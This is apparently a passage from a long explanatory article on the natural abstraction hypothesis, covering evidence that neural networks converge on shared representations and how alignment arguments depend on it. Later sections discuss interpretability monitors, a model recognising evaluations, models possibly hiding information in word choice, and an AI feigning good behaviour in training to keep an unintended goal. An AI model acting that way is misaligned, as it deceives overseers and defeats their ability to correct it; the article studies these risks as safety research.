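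### "Tree" and "justice"

An observer who studied forests but never met a person could probably arrive at something close to the concept "tree", which depends mainly on trees themselves. The observer would have to study people to learn about "justice", which may depend as much on human social instincts and their accidental history as on the thing it describes.

McDougall points out that an accidental history doesn't rule out a short summary. Trees are also products of evolution, but their branching patterns are fairly easy to summarize. People are part of the world too, and "justice" might summarize something about them. Some of its content could be more general. The commenter who drew the contrast allowed that there may be natural concepts related to justice in game theory, the mathematics of how agents with different interests affect each other.

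Another commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post gave a reason to doubt that the trees are a good guide to moral concepts. The commenter argued that people's general knowledge of the world comes largely from one part of the brain, which uses much the same learning method throughout. Values depend more on other parts, which evolved for many specific purposes. If so, people could share natural concepts of objects while their moral concepts remained complicated and specific to humans.

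In a comment on McDougall's summary, Wentworth gave at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less certain about human values themselves. His main reason for doubt is that values can differ widely between distant cultures. He also remarks in AXRP that some words are under social pressure to be bad abstractions, particularly in politics. "Justice" is an obvious candidate, since people on both sides of a dispute have reason to stretch its meaning.

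Researchers could test the concept of justice without asking anyone what it means. They would record the details of many disputes and what happened afterwards, such as strikes, lawsuits and broken friendships, then look for the shortest summary of each dispute that predicts those effects. They would ask people which outcomes were unjust only after finding these summaries. If the answers matched part of the summary in many different societies, "justice" would have a good claim to be a natural abstraction, though one that exists only where there are people.

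## Evidence on whether different learners converge

Convergence is easier to test than human-compatibility, because researchers can show two neural networks the same items and compare their internal activity without first identifying any natural abstractions. Most such comparisons find more similarity than chance would produce, but researchers disagree about how similar the networks are and why.

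### How to measure similarity

A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether both place the same items close together. Comparing the lists number by number would be meaningless, because the 17th number in one network doesn't correspond to the 17th in the other.

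The most common method counts shared nearest neighbours. For each item, researchers find the k items closest to it in each network and calculate what fraction of these k appear in both lists. The score is the average of these fractions, so it runs from 0 to 1.

This score ignores exact distances. Suppose one network places "cat", "dog" and "car" at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 2.5. In both networks the cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and the car's nearest neighbour is the dog, so with k = 1 the score is a perfect 1. But in the first network the car is ten times as far from the cat as the dog is, and in the second it is only two and a half times as far. A stricter score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items. It reaches 1 only if the two arrangements match apart from shifts, rotations, reflections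 and overall size.

Researchers can also fit a map from one network's representation to another's. In model stitching, they run the first layers of one network, pass the output through a simple fitted map, and feed the result into the later layers of another. If the combined network still works well, the two representations are compatible up to that map.

All these scores have to be compared with a chance baseline, the score that unrelated representations would get. For shared neighbours, the baseline is k/(n − 1) with k neighbours and n items, which is just under 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 items. For CKA, it depends on the networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that reduces to p/(n − 1) when the points in both networks vary equally along p directions. With 1,024 items, that is about 0.1 for 100 directions and 0.3 for 300, so networks that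 use more directions score higher even if their representations are unrelated. A fitted map can also match unrelated representations, because a weighted sum with 1,000 weights can reproduce almost any 1,000 values. Researchers therefore have to test the map on items they didn't use to fit it.

Choosing the best-matching pair of layers inflates the scores further. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they usually try every pair and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs. If the scores were independent and varied only by chance, the highest would typically be about three standard deviations above the average.

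Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both problems by shuffling. They repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers, each time matching the items in one network with random items in the other. The corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the original score and c is a score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. If c is 0.4, an original score of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.17.

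### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current debate began when Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They compared 78 vision models and found that models that could solve more tasks were more similar to one another.

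Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the vision models only the pictures and the language models only the captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that the networks shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. That is about sixteen times as many as chance would give. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap to a perfect score is noise or a real difference.

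Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns events that tend to occur together. Suppose two events each happen in 1% of all moments. If they were independent, they would coincide in 0.01% of moments. If they coincide in 0.5% instead, that is 50 times as often, and the logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. Huh and colleagues show that a common type of learner, which is trained to distinguish pairs of observations made close together in time from random pairs, learns a similarity between two observations equal to this logarithm plus a constant. If every event produces its own distinct picture and its own distinct sentence, the logarithms are the same for pictures and sentences. A learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on sentences should then arrive at the same similarities.

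Real pictures and sentences don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues mention that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may not convey what a total eclipse is like. They also limit their argument to systems that must do many different tasks. They warn that AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make systems converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

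The argument also doesn't depend on the world having short summaries. It would hold in world B, where 500 separate values link the two halves, as long as the learners had the capacity to represent all of them. Evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is therefore evidence that learners agree, but not that they agree on low-dimensional summaries of what matters far away.

### How much similarity survives better tests

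Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using their shuffling method to correct the scores. CKA correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the overall arrangement or on the distances.

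Shi and colleagues think this conclusion about the overall arrangement goes too far. The shuffled runs search all the layers, so their highest scores come from whichever layer has the highest chance level, even if the real similarity lies in another layer. In some model families, this chance level grows with model size as fast as the real score does, so the correction removes the trend. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and used the original method of preparing the data, larger models still had higher corrected CKA in all four language-model families they tested.

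But whether bigger models appear to agree more depends heavily on how the data are prepared. The original method limits extreme activations, then rescales each activation vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues did not limit extreme activations for one family of language models, the correlation between size and shared neighbours at the middle layers went from 0.84 to −0.92. The claim that bigger models agree more is therefore less secure than the claim that models agree more than they would by chance.

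In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned the size of the test set. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, so two networks can agree simply because the set contains no closer match. With millions of pictures, the networks can produce different but sensible matches. A vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car.

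One study compared a vision model and a language model on larger and larger collections. With ten neighbours, their score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. When the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection, the score between the vision model and the language model stayed about the same as the collection grew.

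The test requires finer distinctions as the number of items grows, so the fall in score isn't evidence that the similarity was due to chance. A score of 0.135 is about 14 times the chance level for 1,024 items, while 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million. Shi and colleagues make this point in their reply, and their measurements show how the loss depends on the networks. The typical score changed as follows each time the number of pictures doubled.

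| Networks compared | Loss in shared neighbours per doubling |
|---|---|
| A vision model and a language model | About 33% |
| Two vision models | About 14% |
| Two copies of one language model, trained from different random starting points | About 1% |
| Unrelated networks | 50% |

Koepke and colleagues also looked at which parts of the arrangement vision and language models share. Using ImageNet pictures with long computer-written captions, they correlated all the distances in one network with those in the other. The correlation was 0.75 with only the three main directions of variation in each network, and 0.55 with all directions. Models of the same type matched on the finer directions, so those directions weren't just noise. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100–250 words.

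Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. This is a problem for the claim that all networks converge on a single representation, but less of one for the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which learners share summaries and can differ in what else they keep. However, if the missing details include concepts such as "a car seen from the side", a defender has to explain why those are not natural abstractions, or why a language model doesn't need them.

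Alignment scores also depend on the test items as much as on the networks. Natural collections rarely pair each picture with exactly one caption, and when Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each picture, or more pictures for each caption, the scores fell. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data it receives, so differences between models are unlikely to explain alignment fully.

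You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tested whether agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links each pair of networks shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared, so most of the result repeats what was already known about close neighbours.

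The next test by You and colleagues gave less credit for shared links whose lengths differed. Under a lenient rule, the networks kept about 85% of their score, which suggests that lengths typically differed by around 15%. Under a strict rule, which gives almost no credit for a 10% difference, they kept about 6%. A drop of this kind is unavoidable, but larger models' tendency to agree more also faded as the rule became stricter, which is better evidence that networks aren't converging on exact distances.

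### Translating text without a dictionary

Agreement between text models is much stronger. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that translates one model's embeddings into another's without needing any text that both models have embedded. This is a bit like matching two unlabelled maps of the same country using only the pattern of the towns.

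The program received a million short passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another. It learned to translate embeddings in both directions. Translated points had to be indistinguishable from real ones, a point translated there and back had to return to where it started, and points that were close together had to stay close.

The researchers then translated the embeddings of new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings was the right one. Some of the models were so alike that their embeddings matched without translation, so those pairs weren't much of a test. For the other 14 combinations, leaving the embeddings unchanged never produced the right match, but the program was right between 82% and 100% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for random guessing.

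This is good evidence that text models are similar in a way that makes translating between them fairly easy. Models could contain the same information and still be hard to translate between. But the program was trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, and it did much worse on medical records. It was right 60% of the time between one pair of models and only 1% between another. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. Their conjecture covers only networks with the same objective and the same kind of input.

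### Identical networks that differ

Disagreement between nearly identical networks should count against convergence. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine the operations of a mathematical group, such as rotations. According to *Natural Abstractions*, networks with the same architecture, trained on data in the same order, still learned different representations, and in different orders.

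Arithmetic on a clock face shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has to add numbers from 0 to 6 and start again at 0 after 6, so that 3 + 5 = 1. It can place the seven numbers evenly around a circle in their usual order and add their angles. It can also place each number at two or three times its usual angle, and adding the angles still gives the right answer. The neighbours of 0 are 1 and 6 in the usual order, 3 and 4 when the angles are doubled, and 2 and 5 when they are tripled. Three networks could therefore each use a different arrangement and do the task perfectly, although no two numbers are neighbours in more than one arrangement.

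This counts against the claim that every learner uses the same abstraction for the same job. It fits the weaker claim that learners' abstractions come from a small fixed set, because the clock example has only three such circles, with no continuum between them. The task is also unusually symmetrical, in that nothing in it makes one arrangement better than another, just as nothing in world B makes one cell more useful than another. In a less symmetrical world, one solution might be simpler or more reliable than the rest.

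Shi and colleagues studied another way for copies of a network to differ. Suppose a network multiplies its input by e and then by w, and the task requires only that e × w = 1. The network can use e = 1 and w = 1, or e = 4 and w = ¼, and give the same output. With many inputs, each copy can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the distances between inputs in its representation. More data doesn't remove these differences, because every copy already gives the right output.

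A small penalty on large weights removes the freedom, because here e² + w² is smallest when both are 1. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reproduce their inputs. Without the penalty, none of the 48 pairs agreed on distances or neighbours at any finite sample size. With it, pairs agreed reliably when there were at least 4,096 training examples. Agreement between these networks therefore depended on a shared training penalty as well as a shared world.

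Ordinary image classifiers agreed more than this theory predicted. Even without the penalty, all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours in the part of the network the researchers tested. *Natural Abstractions* also lists mixed results from earlier work. Image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify pictures in a similar order, but some of their features appear in only one network. Different training runs of the language model BERT also generalise differently to new tasks.

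### People, animals and machines

Networks also resemble people in some ways. Huh and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in 2018, in which networks judged the similarity of pictures much as people do, even when they had not been trained to imitate human judgements. Huh and colleagues also found that colours are arranged in roughly the same way in human perception, in language models, and in a representation calculated from how often colours occur together in photographs.

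The colour result suggests that a network can learn how colours relate without eyes. But people wrote the text, and ordinary cameras record red, green and blue because those match human vision. A network trained on spectrometer readings from many kinds of material would be a better test, since its data wouldn't share the limits of the human eye.

Comparisons with brains have a similar problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives predictions from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If brains and networks are approaching the same representation of reality, then larger models and models trained on more tasks or several kinds of input should match brain activity better. Even if all these predictions came true, the match might come from the human text that language models learn from.

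Evidence from animals avoids this problem because animals don't learn from human records. A review quoted in *Natural Abstractions* reports that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond only to edges or patterns at a particular angle. The first layers of artificial vision networks often learn similar detectors. This is some of the best evidence that very different learners converge because of what the world looks like, since objects have edges no matter what is viewing them.

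In some mammals, but not others, neurons that respond most to edges at different angles form a pinwheel pattern across the surface of the visual cortex. This is weak evidence against convergence, because the location of neurons matters less than what they respond to. The bigger limitation is that an edge is a very simple feature. Comparing how species represent a concept like "predator" would be more informative, because they have different predators and different ways of noticing them.

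### Agreement that breaks under pressure

Two learners can agree about every ordinary item and still have different concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. A person sees an apple with a little noise, but the network classifies it as a toaster with high confidence. Searching for the image that the network scores as most apple-like also produces something that doesn't look much like an apple to people.

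A small change can have such a large effect because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Random changes of 0.01 per pixel mostly cancel, so they typically shift the total by about 1. But someone who knows the weights can give each change the same sign as its pixel's weight, which shifts the total by 100. Ordinary pictures almost never contain such a pattern, so a test on ordinary pictures won't reveal that the classifier depends on it.

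Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained the classifiers mentioned earlier, which have to give consistent answers at several resolutions. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the image changes that fool these classifiers make sense to people. The change that turns a cloud into a mountain adds a dark outline and uses the white of the cloud as snow. The one that turns an elephant into a dinosaur makes the elephant green and adds spikes.

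This is probably because low resolution averages out fine patterns. If one pixel goes up by 0.01 and its neighbour goes down by 0.01, their average doesn't change. An attack that has to work at every resolution therefore needs large, visible changes. This suggests that human-like visual concepts depend partly on a design that people and these classifiers share, though the need to recognise things at different distances could lead many other learners to the same design.

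The weight this example deserves depends on how hard people have tried to break the classifiers. A defence can seem strong because the usual searches for attacks fail, yet still be vulnerable to an attack designed around it. Changes that look meaningful to people show that the classifiers have some human-like features, but they may also have features that aren't human-like.

Researchers nearly always calculate neighbour scores and fitted maps on ordinary pictures and text. The results are evidence that two networks agree under normal conditions, but they provide little information about whether the networks would still agree if someone, or another system, searched hard for cases where they differ.

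### Four explanations for the agreement

Learners might agree because they learn about the same world, learn from data that people made, have similar architectures, or acquire similar objectives in training. These causes can act together, but if two learners still agree when one cause is absent, that cause isn't necessary for their agreement.

| Evidence of agreement | What differed | What the learners still shared |
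|---|---|---|
| Vision models (Huh and colleagues) | Architecture, objective and dataset | Pictures taken by people |
| Vision and language models (Gröger and colleagues; Koepke and colleagues) | Kind of input and objective | A world recorded and described by people |
| Text embeddings (Jha and colleagues) | Dataset and details of the architecture | Human text and similar objectives |
| Edge detectors in animals and networks (*Natural Abstractions*) | Kind of learner, and human-made data in the case of animals | A world with edges, and the need to see |
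| Chess concepts in AlphaZero (McGrath and colleagues) | Human games | The rules of chess and the aim of winning |

No single architecture or dataset explains all of this convergence, and Hebart's study of 162 vision models is consistent with that conclusion. But most of the networks are similar in broader ways, since they learn by gradient descent and many are transformers, the design behind modern language models.

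Sharing a training objective seems to affect whether models agree on distances more than whether they agree on nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove this in an idealised model with two common training objectives. A squared distance D under the first objective becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) under the second, where t is a fixed number. With t = ½, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73, so their order stays the same but their ratio changes. This can't be the main reason that real vision and language models differ, however, because when the researchers allowed for any stretching of this kind, it explained almost none of the remaining mismatch.

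The hardest explanation to rule out is that networks agree because they learn from human-made data. Nearly all the large networks learn from photographs, captions and articles that people chose to produce. Scores are low between image and text models and high between text models, as we would expect whether much of the agreement came from the type of record or from the world itself. The world could produce this pattern because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains, and models trained on different parts of the world should agree only about what those parts share.

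Astronomical data has much less human influence. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) uses two sky surveys that observed the same objects with different filters, depths and resolutions. Earlier work on such surveys found that larger models agreed more about which objects were neighbours. Nobody wrote captions for these objects, so human language can't explain the result. People designed the telescopes and decided where to point them, but it is hard to see how that alone would make larger models agree more.

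The study also distinguishes two meanings of "convergence". Larger models might arrange the objects more similarly before any map is fitted, or their arrangements might remain different but become easier to translate with a fitted linear map. Wentworth's claim requires only the second, provided the map is simple and works on new objects.

Simulated environments give researchers even more control. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares models that learn to predict what will happen in the same environment. For several pairs of good models, a simple map between their representations preserved their ability to plan, although the architecture limited which models were compatible. Planning is a stricter test than finding neighbours, because the translated representation has to be good enough for choosing actions. But all the models were trained to predict, so we can't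 tell from this result whether their compatibility comes from the shared environment or the shared objective.

### An experiment that could separate them

Wentworth proposed testing convergence in a simulated world whose short summary researchers already know. Researchers could extend this experiment by varying the learner's data, architecture and objective one at a time, since each is a possible cause of convergence. The data could be raw sensor readings, or descriptions written by an earlier learner with its own vocabulary, which would stand in for human-made data. The architecture could be a neural network, or a program produced by evolution or a search for equations. The objective could be to predict the world, or to achieve a wide range of goals in it.

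This gives eight kinds of learner and 28 pairs of different kinds. In four of those pairs, the learners differ in all three ways and share only the world. In 12 pairs, they differ in just one way, so comparing them would show how much each feature matters.

Comparing copies of the same learner, trained from different random starting points, would give the highest agreement one could reasonably expect. Shuffling the items would give the chance level. If copies scored 0.61, chance was 0.01 and two completely different learners scored 0.31, the different learners would have reached half of the possible agreement above chance. Researchers should choose the layers, data preparation and test set size in advance, since all of these have changed the conclusions of earlier studies.

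If sharing a world is enough to make learners converge, the four pairs that share nothing else should score nearly as high as copies do. If human-made data is the main cause, learners that read the same descriptions should agree closely with each other but much less with learners given raw readings. A similar drop in agreement between learners with different architectures or different objectives would suggest that convergence depends mainly on that feature instead.

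High agreement alone would not show that the learners had found the world's summary. The researchers would also need to check that the known summary can be read from what the learners share, and to run the world B control described earlier, in which learners that share only the world should not agree. Finally, they would search for small changes to the sensor readings that greatly alter one learner's version of the summary, and test whether those changes alter the other learners' versions in the same way.

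## Which alignment arguments depend on which claim

Most arguments about AI alignment concern one AI system and a handful of concepts, so they don't depend on every kind of learner using the same concepts. An argument can therefore hold even if a central claim of the hypothesis is false. Six arguments rely on the hypothesis, in very different ways.

### Alignment by default

The most optimistic argument is that ordinary training might produce an aligned AI. Wentworth made this argument in *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), though he gave it only about a 10% chance of working.

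The argument starts with a system that learns only to predict the world. People are part of the world, so a system that predicts it well enough must contain information about what they value. For later training to use that information, the system must represent the values simply, such as by one direction in its internal activity. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values in the same way that their bodies do, but nobody would know where in it to look.

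Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. His reason was that many networks already have such a representation of trees, which are also products of evolution. He suggested that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, which would make values one component of the summary "human".

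Developers would then train the system on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers. These data are always an imperfect stand-in for people's values, but a system that already represents those values could score well just by using them. Wentworth gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the first step worked. Multiplying the two figures gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate. He put the chance of long-term success at perhaps half that, because people would have to rely on this AI to help align its successors without being sure that it was itself aligned.

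In a later comment on McDougall's summary of the hypothesis, he explained that the 70% covered only the hypothesis itself and the claim that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He also raised that estimate to at least 85%. *Alignment By Default*, however, applies the 70% to human values themselves. The difference affects the argument because two people can share the concept of liberty and still disagree about how much safety to give up for it. A system that represented only the inputs would have the concepts of liberty and safety, but training would still have to teach it how to weigh one against the other. We therefore can't replace the 70% with 85% and conclude that alignment by default has become more likely.

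McDougall's main objection is to the training step. A system that can represent what people value can probably also represent what people say they value, and what they say fits human feedback better. Wentworth had seen this problem, but he hoped that the data might be good enough to lead the system to human values and too noisy for it to work out how people had produced the data. He admitted that there might be no data that meets both conditions.

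A rough calculation suggests that noise helps less than he hoped. Suppose a system prefers simple explanations that fit its ratings well. "What people value" and "what raters approve of" imply opposite ratings for 2% of answers, and random errors reverse 10% of the ratings. Each answer on which the two differ then provides about 2.5 bits of evidence for approval on average. If approval takes 30 more bits to describe in the system's internal language, it starts out a billion times less likely, but the system will still switch to it after about 600 ratings. If errors reverse 40% of the ratings, the switch takes about 13,000. But the added noise also delays, by about the same factor, the point at which the system first distinguishes human values from unrelated concepts, and developers can easily collect more than 13,000 ratings. If approval is as simple to describe as values, there is no period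 in which the system favors values over approval.

This argument depends on human-compatibility holding for values themselves and on predictive systems converging on a representation that is easy to use. If only the inputs to values are natural abstractions, developers could still aim for something less ambitious, such as an AI that follows instructions. If predictive systems don't converge on human concepts, they still contain the information about values, but training can't easily use it.

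*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) describes a direct test for a simple representation. The researchers reduced language models' embeddings to the few directions along which they vary most, then fitted a simple model to see whether those directions contained enough information about human wellbeing to classify examples correctly. With a single direction, the model only has to learn which end is better. This is a good test of simplicity, but it can't distinguish values from approval unless the examples include cases where the two differ.

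### Aiming an AI at one of its own concepts

Wentworth's later *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022) proposed that developers choose an AI's goal directly instead of leaving the choice to training. They would find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find the part of the AI that searches for plans, and rewire the search to pursue that concept. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

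The proposal works only if the AI has a usable concept of a suitable target, which could be human values, what the user intends, or a willingness to accept correction. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values". The AI must also have a general-purpose search, one that can work towards many different goals.

The first premise is much weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis, because only this AI has to share the concept with people. The shared concept doesn't have to be natural. For example, language models have a concept of star signs because people write about them, and developers could in principle aim a search at that concept. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem suits this situation, since it concerns just two agents.

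Naturalness matters more if the AI keeps learning. An AI might replace a concept it learned from human writing, as doctors replaced "dropsy", and a goal defined using the old concept could then no longer have a clear meaning. The AI should be more likely to keep a concept that is a natural abstraction.

The translation also has to be short. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth explains that if a human concept needed a very long description in the AI's internal language, developers would need extremely high precision to install it. If they got each piece of a description right 99.9% of the time, they would have a 95% chance of getting a 50-piece description entirely right, but less than a 1% chance with 5,000 pieces. If the translation were too long to fit in the AI at all, Wentworth thinks we would lose nearly every technical approach, including reliable instruction-following.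 The exception he mentions is a goal that even a very alien AI would find natural, and Yudkowsky has some hope that willingness to accept correction is such a goal.

A commenter on *The Plan*, which still includes retargeting, doubts that the concepts we would most want to use are natural for an AI. The commenter accepts that natural abstractions exist, but excludes concepts that depend on a mind's design, such as love and humour. How people's values change as they learn and reflect may also depend on that design. If so, developers would have to aim the AI at something like what people would want after much more thought, and the commenter doesn't expect an AI to form that concept without being taught it.

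The premise about search is just as uncertain. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* noted that the chess program Stockfish relies on specialised rules for judging whether a position is winning. If you retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those rules and its tables of solved endings would be useless. Another commenter argued that developers would have to change a search's shortcuts as well as its goal. Wentworth replied to this second objection that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide for any starting point and any exit. He added that people retarget themselves constantly, and gave the example of a colleague who, over a couple of years, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas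 and set the moderation rules for a website.

This argument uses the natural abstraction hypothesis twice, since Wentworth suggests that natural abstractions could be shortcuts that serve many goals. If they aren't, an AI might share our concept perfectly but be bad at pursuing it.

Even if both premises hold, someone still has to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent AI, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *Convergence of abstractions* discusses a closely related idea, building a simple optimiser that points to a system's representation of human values, and calls it far from a sufficient plan but possibly a key stage in a more gradual one.

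### Reading an AI's internal activity in human terms

Monitoring an AI requires the same kind of overlap between its concepts and ours, but can tolerate many more errors. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* describes a hypothetical warning light that comes on whenever a language model represents supervillainy. Users can ignore the light if they asked for a superhero comic, but should discard the answer and try again if they asked for help with a disarmament conference. The light must come on for nearly every real case, but false alarms are acceptable.

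Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the light comes on for 95% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. More than 90% of the alarms are false, but people now have to check about 1,100 answers instead of 100,000.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes two language models trained together. One turns a model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description has kept most of the information. This setup is close to a direct test of whether an AI's internal states translate into human language.

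Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that, according to the descriptions, Anthropic's model Claude took 26% of the problems in a standard programming test to be an evaluation, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The contrast suggests that the descriptions reflect something real, but the model that writes them might recognise a typical test problem from the activity and guess the rest. Dubach also notes that the descriptions can contain false statements and vary with the network layer they come from. In principle, two models trained together could hide information in their choice of words, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that an ordinary reader would understand the description correctly.

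Another method, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers by estimating how activity there affects later parts of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Because it applies a single linear map at each layer, its results are good evidence that translation is easy, at least for the concepts it finds.

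Developers increasingly need such tools because they can rely less on what models write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors based partly on translating internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Human concepts seem to describe a useful part of what happens inside these models, but nobody has shown that they describe all of it.

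This progress also bears on a disagreement about whether interpretability needs a mathematical theory first. Wentworth has argued that researchers must begin by understanding mathematically what kinds of structure exist in the world, because they need to know what a network's internal parts correspond to. *Natural Abstractions* agreed that the correspondence matters but said ordinary interpretability research was already finding it. The 2026 methods support the second view, since their designers didn't need a theory of natural abstractions. A theory could still help explain when the methods will fail.

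This argument doesn't depend much on why models share our concepts, since we can read a model even if it has them only because it learned from human text. If convergence fails for very different learners, we can still read language models but shouldn't expect the same methods to work on a system that learned from raw sensor data. If human concepts stop fitting even the model we are reading, we have only what Wentworth calls weak correlations, which might hold in tests and fail in new situations.

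### Defining "agent" and "value"

Some researchers want definitions that would apply to any AI system, however it works. They want to examine a physical system and determine mathematically whether it has goals and what they are.

*E. coli*'s search for sugar, which Wentworth describes on AXRP, shows why this is hard. The cell tracks the sugar concentration and keeps swimming while it rises. When it falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists naturally say that the cell wants sugar and gathers information about where it is, but their equations describe only chemical reactions, and nobody knows how to get from those equations to the goal.

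Wentworth treats the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as an abstraction, because physics has no fundamental boundary there. Only a summary of the agent affects everything outside that boundary. A definition of human values also relies on abstraction, because it has to link the things people care about, such as trees, to the physical world. This practical problem led Wentworth to the hypothesis.

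The same idea could help define side effects. Developers might want an AI that does its job without changing much else, but every action disturbs countless air molecules. If only a few summaries matter far away, developers could measure the AI's impact by how much it changes those summaries.

All this requires abstractability, at least for agents and the things they affect. It hardly depends on convergence, because a definition of "agent" could be correct even if no AI had formed the concept. Defining human values also requires the things people care about to be summaries of this kind, which is a fairly weak version of human-compatibility.

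If abstractability fails, researchers could still define agents in simplified settings such as computer games, where a programmer has already drawn the boundaries, but they would have no general way to extend those definitions to the physical world.

A more practical objection is that research on agents may not have to wait for a theory of abstraction. *Natural Abstractions* compares this to probability, which people can use very successfully without learning the advanced mathematics behind its formal definitions. It also points out that "agent" may be closer to a mathematical concept than to a physical one like "tree", and the current theory covers only physical concepts.

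Wentworth answers that the direct approach has been slow, and that studying real systems helps correct bad definitions. For example, some theorems suggest that any trader whom nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising a single score. A financial market is very hard to exploit, but its preferences between two shares can depend on which traders got rich earlier, so no single score describes them. A definition of agency based on such scores would therefore exclude markets.

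### Learning the intended goal instead of a proxy

An AI can do well in training by pursuing a proxy, a different goal that happens to coincide with the intended one. Suppose developers train a robot to pick ripe fruit in an orchard where all the ripe fruit is red. The robot may learn to pick red fruit, and nobody will notice until it works in an orchard where the ripe apples are green.

McDougall argues that if the intended goal is a natural abstraction, the AI is more likely to learn it or something basically equivalent. Training would then be less likely to teach it a proxy that stops matching the goal once the AI is in use.

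In the orchard example, "red" is also a natural concept, and a simpler one than "ripe", so naturalness favours the intended goal only over unnatural proxies, such as a strange mixture of colour, size and position on the branch. The argument also depends heavily on discreteness. If there were a continuum of concepts close to "ripe", training could easily settle on one of them, and the difference might appear only in unusual fruit. The argument needs human-compatibility too, because the natural concept has to be the one the developers had in mind.

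McDougall also gave a reason why naturalness might make deception more likely. An AI with an unintended goal might behave well in training so that its developers don't change it. To do this, it must understand well what they want, and a natural goal is easier to understand. One commenter replied that deception should become less likely, because an AI that can easily represent the intended goal may adopt it.

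Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger may depend on whether an AI understands the intended goal before it forms settled goals of its own. If it does, training can lead it to adopt the intended goal. If it forms a different goal first, it can keep that goal and still behave as the developers want once it understands what they intend, so training has little left to correct. The natural abstraction hypothesis covers which concepts an AI forms, but not when it forms its goals.

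If natural goals have no advantage, developers lose one reason for optimism but can still test for proxies in the usual way, by training on more varied cases. Green apples would have exposed the robot's mistake. Deception is harder to test for because a deceptive AI behaves well on purpose, which is one reason to want good tools for reading its internal activity.

### Letting AI systems act on their own concept of good

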